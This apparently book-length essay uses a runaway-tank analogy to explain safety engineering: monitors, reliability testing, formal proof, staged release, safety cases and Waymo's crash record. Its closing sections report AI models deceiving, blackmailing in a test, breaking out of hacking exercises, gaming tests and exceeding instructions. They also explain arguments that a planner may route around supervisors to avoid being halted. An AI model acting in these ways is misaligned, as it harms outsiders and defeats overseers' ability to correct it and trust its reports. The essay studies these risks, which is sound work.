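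The monitor still needs data on where the buildings are. If the data comes from the same network that labelled the white wall as road, the monitor will not stop the tank. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a learned component leaves the system exposed to faults that the copies share, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The tank's monitor could use a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything solid, regardless of how the cameras' network labels it. The scanner would also make the tank stop for tall grass, because it does not identify objects.

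A rule such as "keep away from buildings where people live" is harder to write as a formula than "stop 10 metres from anything solid", because it depends on learned perception. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing such rules an open challenge and proposes building them from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent what its sensors detect. One of its example rules requires a robot to hold on to an object until it reaches a deposit box. Such rules let the monitor check more, but its results then depend on how well the embeddings represent the scene.

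Another approach is to vary the monitor's margin. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes a safety filter that allows for larger errors when its perception system is less certain. If the margin were 2 metres on a familiar road and 12 metres in fresh snow, the tank at 40 km/h would brake 18.8 metres from a building when on the road and 28.8 metres away when in the snow, assuming its brakes worked equally well on both. This would avoid many needless stops. But the method is supported by experiments and comes with no guarantee, and the wider margin helps only if the network's uncertainty rises when it is wrong. If the network mistook a white wall for road with low uncertainty, the filter would keep the narrow margin.

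Engineers can also reduce needless stops by letting the complex and simple parts exchange information. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the learned part and the safety part cooperate to detect what is around the vehicle. But an error in one part can also reach the other through these exchanges. If that raised the share of control faults that disable the tank's protection from 1 percent to 5 percent, collisions would rise from 2 to almost 6 per million hours.

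## Testing, proof and learning after release

The calculated collision rates for the tank's emergency stop depend on guesses about how often its parts fail. To find the real rate, the army has to drive the tank and count collisions, which takes longer the rarer they are.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the tank drives for n hours without a collision. If its true rate is r collisions per hour, the chance of such a clean run is about e^(−rn). A bad tank can have a lucky run, so testers usually rule out only the rates that would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they cannot rule out is

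r = 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a collision, the army can claim with 95 percent confidence that the tank has fewer than one collision per 1,000 hours. If one collision happens during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the same claim needs 4,700 hours. The rule also applies only if the test drives resemble the real ones, so 3,000 hours on a dry range are weak evidence about driving in snow.

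Requirements for aircraft controls can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one machine running continuously, or 342 years with 1,000 machines.

Human drivers set a demanding standard too. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 0.9999999891, and the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

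n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent would require recording 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

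Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. A company can gather useful evidence about injuries before it releases a car, but not about deaths. It could lower the confidence level for deaths, and Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50 percent for components. The distance needed would then fall to 64 million miles without a death, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

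### Why testing cannot certify the most critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

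Engineers repair a program each time it fails, so they might shorten the wait by using the fall in its failure rate to predict when it will be reliable enough. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first repair, 0.26 percent after the third and 0.077 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flights after 23 repairs, but the remaining bugs would by then appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

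Another possibility is to have three separately written programs vote. If each is wrong once in a million inputs and they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on such independence, and Butler and Finelli thought no practical test could confirm it for very reliable programs. For example, suppose two of the programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system is far less safe than its designers believe, yet a 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

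Systems that rarely receive input are an exception. A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second. A program that handles one a day, and that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. The tank's planner resembles the flight program, while a shutdown system that acts a few times a year is closer to the once-a-day program.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a reliability requirement low enough to measure or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) replied that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow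 a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical everywhere, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. A program may already be reliable enough for a billion flights, but nobody can learn this just by running it.

### What an update does to old evidence

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. The TerraMax team changed its program shortly before the race, so its earlier test results were for a version the truck no longer used.

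Suppose the tank has driven 30,000 hours without a collision, so the army can claim fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours. Engineers then update the planner. If one update in 50 introduces a fault that causes a collision every 100 hours, the average extra risk is 1/50 × 1/100, or one collision in 5,000 hours, which is twice the army's limit. Another 500 hours without a collision would nearly rule out such a fault, because a tank that had it would get that far only 0.7 percent of the time. But a tank with a fault that causes a collision every 10,000 hours would pass the same test 95 percent of the time.

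Engineers can keep more of their old evidence if they limit which parts an update can affect and repeat earlier tests on the new version. Limiting an update's effects is harder with a neural network, because retraining affects all of it.

Freezing the software would preserve the evidence from testing, but the conditions on the road would still change. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, describes a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus that March. Cruise said that its model had predicted the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model also rejected laser readings that had correctly detected the bus. Cummings argues that companies must keep updating such models as new vehicles, road works and traffic patterns appear. Every fleet operator therefore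 has to weigh the risk that an update introduces a new mistake against the risk of using an outdated model.

### Simulation, injected faults and hard cases

Testers can learn more per hour by staging rare events than by waiting for them. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles. Testers stage this 1,000 times with a dummy, and the car hits it three times. The estimated rate is 3/1,000 × 1/100,000, or three collisions per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 100 million miles to produce three collisions, and the car would hit real children. But if children run out twice as often as the testers assumed, the true rate is twice as high, and if they are harder to detect than the dummy, the error could be larger still.

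Simulation makes these tests cheaper and lets testers repeat the same scene with every new version of the software. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its simulated car in place of each vehicle. The car avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive, because a car can often avoid starting a crash just by obeying the speed limit and staying in its lane. Both results depend on how well the simulation represents brakes, sensors and other people.

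Marron and colleagues suggest looking for places where a simulation is too simple. If all its pedestrians behave alike, for instance, the developers should find out how real ones behave. The researchers also recommend imagining the machine somewhere harder than its intended setting. A team building a car for a quiet suburb might picture it in a medieval alley packed with tourists, then ask which of the problems it would face there could also occur in the suburb. Developers can find other cases by studying famous failures of similar machines or by asking colleagues to make the system fail.

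*Fault injection* tests the protections by causing faults on purpose. The tank's team could unplug the satellite receiver, delay the radio messages, give the planner an old laser scan or flip bits in the computer's memory. In the Toyota case, a test of this kind stopped one task, and the car's throttle stuck. Such a test can show that a protection fails, as that one did, but not how often the fault occurs on the road.

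None of these methods covers conditions that nobody has thought of. Marron and colleagues expect that some will always remain, because people keep inventing things, machines end up in unfamiliar countries, and attackers look for whatever the developers neglected.

### What a proof proves

For some properties, engineers can replace testing with *formal proof*, a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Suppose the tank must never use more throttle than a set limit, and a small program checks each command:

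- If the throttle command is greater than the limit, send the limit.
- Otherwise, send the throttle command unchanged.

The specification is "the throttle sent is never greater than the limit". If the command is greater than the limit, the program sends the limit. Otherwise, it sends a number that is at most the limit. Both results meet the specification. Every number falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers all of them, including any a tester would never have tried.

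But suppose a negative throttle makes the tank reverse. A command of −100 is below the limit, so the program passes it on, and the tank reverses at full power. The proof is still correct, but the specification left out reversing, just as the points system did for the tank that learned to reverse through the house.

Real proofs have thousands of steps, so engineers use a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean that checks each step. One of the best-known programs verified this way is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls which programs may use the processor and each part of the memory. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C code, and in 2009 its developers completed a proof that this code follows its specification. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or perform an unsafe operation.

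The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, later extended the proof to the machine instructions and showed that the specification implies strong security properties. According to seL4's own website, this greatly reduces what users have to take on trust, and a proof can show the absence of bugs while tests can only reveal some of them.

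A kernel like this could stop a faulty planner in the tank from overwriting the runtime monitor's memory, the kind of interference that Michael Barr alleged in the Camry. It would do less against cosmic rays, which can flip bits, because the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

Other assumptions concern the devices around the processor. Some devices can write to memory without the kernel's checks, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof then holds only if somebody also verifies the programs that control them. The proof of confidentiality also excludes timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems adds that users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody proved. For example, the kernel has no information about houses, so it would run a planner that drives a vehicle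 through one.

Proof is also hard to apply to the tank's neural network, because no one can write a formula for "this image shows a wall". Engineers can more easily prove properties of the monitor, for example that it always brakes in time if the brakes slow the tank by at least 5 metres per second squared. That proof does not apply on wet clay, where the brakes slow the tank less than this.

### AI-assisted proof in 2026

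The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years of work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of proved software more to such labour than to any limit of the theory. The paper describes giving a general coding agent a whole lemma, an intermediate statement in a larger proof, and letting it write that lemma's complete proof. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had built for everyday programming and not for proving theorems.

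By October 2026, agents could also improve working software while keeping it proved correct. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents improved both separate functions and whole applications that the researchers had converted to Lean, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Some of the agents' changes went well beyond individual lines, reordering the computation or removing intermediate data structures. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) points out that proved software was already in use in cryptography, kernels and compilers. AI is therefore making an existing practice easier.

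The same work describes coding agents that avoid tests, alter them or pretend to have passed them. A proof assistant makes this much harder because it rejects any incorrect step, whoever wrote it. Engineers can therefore accept a proof from an agent they don't trust, provided they have checked what it proves. If they ask an agent for a program that never exceeds the throttle limit, it could write one that always sends zero. It would be easy to prove correctly that this program stays within the limit, but the program would never move the tank.

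As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. A person still has to decide what the tank should do when the map doesn't match what the cameras show, and no proof assistant can check whether that decision was sensible.

### Release in stages

Tests before release miss some faults, so careful companies begin with a few machines in a small area. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. The company began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and it kept its driverless cars off motorways throughout those years. It has since added airports and Atlanta.

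Suppose a hidden fault injures one person every million miles, on average. In the 74,000 miles a small fleet drives in its first year, the chance of any injury is about 7 percent, but over 20.9 million miles the fault would injure about 21 people. Starting small limits the harm, but the company will probably not learn of the fault from an injury, so it has to monitor milder events. If the fault causes 50 needlessly hard stops for every injury, the small fleet would have about four of them in its first year, and engineers who investigated could find the fault before anyone got hurt.

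Some problems appear only when a fleet grows. Cummings describes a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations centre and blocked traffic. Stopping is a reasonable response when one car loses contact, but 20 stopped cars can keep ambulances from getting through.

Fleet-wide updates like those in Waymo's recalls can spread a new fault as fast as they fix an old one, so a company can try an update on a few cars first.

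Regulators also need to hear about accidents. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to clean up these reports before using them in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The 1,692 records for July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the written accounts. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which no federal rule makes companies publish. Only Waymo had published enough of it for the study.

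Independent investigators can obtain evidence that a company might prefer not to publish. The NTSB, which investigated the crash in Tempe, cannot write rules or impose fines, but it publishes its findings and recommends changes. In 2026 it opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A company's own account may not be enough. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Cummings wants regulators to limit where such systems may operate, but warned in 2023 that US agencies employed too few people who understood the technology.

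### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, the main claim might be "The tank can safely carry supplies to the depot by the river road, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h." One supporting claim is that the monitor will stop the tank before it reaches a building. The evidence could include a proof of the braking rule, brake tests on wet clay and measurements of the laser scanner's errors. Another is that the emergency stop will still work if the main computer fails. An inspection of the emergency stop's separate battery and a record of regular tests could support that claim.

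This arrangement makes gaps easier to find. If the army wants to drive the tank at night, the reviewers can see that nobody tested it in the dark. If the team replaces the brakes, they know which claims to recheck.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software version is ready for release, then checks that decision against the crash record. The company accepts that a car is not necessarily safe enough just because it has fewer crashes than human drivers.

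The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its writers had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved already assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. A reviewer whose job is to prove the safety case wrong provides some protection against this bias.

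### What the main rules require

The main standards for road vehicles separate faults from dangers that arise when nothing is broken, much as engineers do. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. Manufacturers must rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and must apply stricter development and testing to the worse ones. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers without a fault, such as cameras that cannot cope with a low sun. Manufacturers must search for the conditions that trigger such behaviour. The 2023 edition of UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate.

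The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning, and it sets requirements for supervising self-driving machines. It would not cover the tank, because it excludes military machines.

The tank would come closer to being covered by the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, new tests after changes to the system, and approval by senior officials before some weapons are developed and before they are fielded. Much of the decision about what counts as "appropriate" is left to those officials. Read generously, the requirement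 could be met by a crew like the one near Karbala, with a ready launcher in automatic mode.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the best-documented safety record of any driverless fleet. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison covering about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024.

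| Study | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo stands to gain from a good result, but it publishes the underlying data, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction and are just as favourable.

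The IIHS study is independent of Waymo except for the mileage, which only Waymo could supply. Its main difficulty was that a driverless car's operator must report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. The three researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 percent of them. These judgements are subjective, but the result agrees with studies that used other methods.

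The benefit varied from city to city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on very few miles. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that the differences may reflect inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is at least a reason not to assume that the next city will benefit as much.

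Critics also object to the comparison group. Streetsblog calls the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo would compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

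Empty cars also help explain the low injury rate. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car. This cannot explain the airbag figures, because airbags inflate in empty cars as well.

In 2023 Cummings wrote that other drivers seemed to rear-end self-driving cars about twice as often as they rear-ended human-driven cars. The newer data contradict this for Waymo. Other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40 percent less often, although chance could account for that difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often.

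Waymo has so far driven too few miles to settle the question about deaths, as the company itself says. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles, so one or two for Waymo would not show which is safer. Waymo also combines the miles of every software version, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. The good record of older versions could therefore mask a dangerous new one for a while.

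This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole operation causes fewer injuries than ordinary driving in those places, but much weaker evidence that any one of the company's practices reduces injuries. Waymo's cars have laser scanners, obey speed limits, avoid snow and can ask remote staff for help, and the company introduced them gradually and kept correcting the software. No other fleet has published enough data to separate these effects. Cruise also began with small fleets and restricted areas, but 35 percent of its incidents were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates without Cruise's mileage.

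### What can be learned from airliners

Commercial aviation has a much longer record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had about a one in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack each time they boarded a flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times smaller.

Airlines, manufacturers and regulators adopted many of the practices described here during those decades, including hazard analysis, independent investigation and repeated tests of critical software. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, and pilots began to rehearse emergencies in simulators. There was no comparison group of airlines without accident investigators, so the effect of investigations is hard to separate from that of the other changes. Even a single device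 can be hard to assess. US airlines had to install alarms that warn pilots of approaching ground by the end of 1975, and crashes into hillsides became rarer, but at about the same time air traffic controllers began to receive automatic warnings of aircraft flying too low.

Regulators and manufacturers can also learn too slowly from accidents. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after new software, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Within weeks, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

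## How far the tank comparison holds for AI systems

People usually compare AI systems to a runaway tank to make one of two points. The first is that a machine can do damage without malice or consciousness, so a person can worry about a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. The second, meant to reassure, is that AI companies have reason to repair models that do damage, just as an army has every reason to repair tanks that drive through houses.

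The easier point to accept is that a machine can do harm without malice, and even people who expect AI to do far worse than wreck houses agree. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022). Deep Blue calculated where each move could lead and preferred moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. Karnofsky calls this "aiming" at checkmate, although the computer wanted nothing. In the same sense, an AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price might deceive the seller because deception would help it do so. The tank comparison leaves out the possibility that a machine without malice may still make plans.

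### Whether makers will repair what does damage

A maker's incentive to repair a machine depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for. Suppose a fault will cause $400 million of damage, and repairing it before release would cause a delay that costs the maker $100 million. A maker that has to pay for all the damage will repair the fault. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits or lost customers, it loses $40 million by releasing the faulty machine, which is $60 million less than the delay would cost. If a rival would also use the delay to take business worth another $400 million, waiting costs $500 million, so even a maker that pays for all the damage loses less by releasing the machine without the repair.

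Harm from the imaginary army is close to the easiest kind to notice and trace, because when a tank ends up in a kitchen, the damage is visible immediately and the tank's owner is obvious.

OpenAI took a loss of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions. OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

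OpenAI acted on its own tests, before any customer could complain. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so holding a model back was a limited sacrifice. Customers would also have disliked a product that deceived them. The case is good evidence that a maker will hold back a model that would harm its paying customers, but weaker evidence that it will do so when the harm would fall on anyone else.

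A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, harmed outsiders. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise much like the ones in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, who had presumably never agreed to take part.

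Harm can also go unnoticed for months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test. Anthropic found out only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so it could not respond to the break-in for seven months.

The companies responded once such cases became public. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). That supports the reassuring version of the comparison, since much of the harm had fallen on outsiders.

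Competition, however, gives companies a reason not to slow down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and he quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic business, including its support for a Californian AI law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. He conceded some mistakes, but argued that a company raises standards across the industry far more effectively when it is at the frontier.

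Both lists can be accurate. But a company whose influence on safety depends on staying ahead of its rivals will lose that influence if it pauses long enough for them to catch up.

### The case for ordinary engineering

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft made an early version of the engineering case in 2015. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, they called for research on the loss of control over machines even if the risk was small and distant. They urged more attention to nearer problems, such as bugs, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, and awkward handovers between machines and people. The clock error at Dhahran and the crash in Tempe both fit that list. But AI systems in 2015 could not carry out a long task on a computer by themselves, so the list is a better guide to the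 machines of that time than to present models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a fuller version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

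Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how slowly people adopt technology where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of driving had to be safe enough to justify the next. Organisations that predict crime or child abuse still mostly use simple, decades-old statistics, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. When automated trading seemed to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, new rules halted trading during violent price swings. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system will have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gives it a dangerous job, and that a machine as literal as Mickey's broom would fail at that stage.

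An example that Narayanan and Kapoor use to explain why adoption is slow also shows a weakness in this filter. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly repeating doctors' diagnoses. The tool reached patients because the test had the same flaw as the training.

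They also hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. The events of 2026 do not fit this view well. Claude's break-ins happened during tests. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26 percent of AI development tasks. The approvals that slow a medical device do not apply when a laboratory uses a new model on its own computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

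Journalists made a related argument in 2025 about frightening test results. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a role in a fictional company and emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argued that the testers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step, and that the output was a failure of engineering. He pointed out that when a self-propelled lawnmower runs over someone's foot, people blame the sensors or the design and don't claim that the mower decided to hurt anyone.

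This way of talking keeps attention on the people who built the machine, but it can also excuse them too easily. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. A wrong setting did connect the earlier tests to the internet, but AISI turned on internet access deliberately, so no such mistake explains the nine runs in its exercise.

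When a model breaks out of an exercise, that is still a design failure, but it is harder to say whether engineers know how to repair that kind of failure.

### A machine that plans around its supervisors

Karnofsky thinks a system that aims for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than one that does incidental damage. He expects training by trial and error to produce such aims. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers and is mistaken about five of the questions. A model that answers honestly gets 95 good marks, while one that tells the judge whatever the judge will believe gets 100. Training therefore favours the second model, although nobody wanted a model that deceives. The company can penalise any deception it notices, but any it misses is rewarded. Karnofsky adds that avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help with almost any aim.

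His conclusion that disaster is likely depends on the strong assumptions that AI becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity, that developers keep using today's methods, and that they take no specific countermeasures. Developers do take some countermeasures, such as shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so his argument is a better guide to what they must prevent than to what will happen.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar case in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a capable machine with a wrong objective poses a different danger from a broken one because it has a reason to keep people from correcting it. For example, a robot ordered to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off.

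Suppose the tank's planner gets 1,000 points for reaching the depot and can predict what the officer will do. If the tank takes the road, there is a 20 percent chance that the officer halts it and it scores nothing, so the road is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 points on average. A track behind a wood takes longer, which loses 100 points, but no radio signal reaches it, so the officer cannot halt the tank there. The track is therefore worth 900 points, and the planner chooses it, even though it has no instruction to avoid officers and no dislike of them.

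The tank that drove through the houses would have stopped if an order had reached it in time, but this one's planner picks a route where no order can reach it. That undermines the usual reliability calculations for emergency stops, which assume that stops fail by chance or because of shared parts. A stop that fails once in 100 uses gives much less protection against a planner that searches for the conditions in which it fails.

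The tank's designers could prevent this by leaving the officer out of the planner's calculations. A language model learns how people behave from the text it trains on, so its makers can't easily do the same. Most of Claude's unintended actions on websites worked around restrictions. These were mild examples of planning past an obstacle.

As a remedy, Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the planner gives a short cut an 80 percent chance of being harmless, worth 1,000 points, and a 20 percent chance of leading through a house, worth minus 5,000. If it drives where nobody can stop it, its expected score is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 5,000 = −200 points. If it stays within reach of an officer who knows whether a house is in the way and will halt it if so, its expected score is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800, so the uncertain planner does better by letting the officer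 interfere. The benefit disappears if the planner becomes wrongly certain that the short cut is harmless, or if it predicts that the officer will halt it for no good reason.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Whether capable systems will fail more like Russell's robot or more like a blundering tank is partly a matter for experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

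error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. *Variance* measures how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. Suppose four tanks each try twice to stop at a line:

| Tank | Metres past the line | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | −3 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
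| C | 1 and 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| D | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The researchers call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. Tank A makes the same mistake every time, as a machine with a wrong objective would, while Tank B's mistakes follow no pattern.

The difference between random and consistent errors matters when many copies of a model are in use. Suppose 1,000 copies each do the same 100 jobs. If the model fails at random once in 100 attempts, about ten copies will fail at each job. If it always fails at one particular job and never at the others, all 1,000 copies will fail at that job. The failure rate is 1 percent either way, but only the consistent error affects every user at once, and asking another copy to check the work won't reveal it. A different model may not help much either. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike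 as the models get larger. The errors in Knight and Leveson's student programs were also partly alike.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In most of them, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions on advanced science or general knowledge, for which the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Others were repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests, and safety questions, including one about disconnecting the model. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, so they could compare how fast a network learns the right goal with how fast it learns to pursue that goal steadily.

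As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were less consistent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

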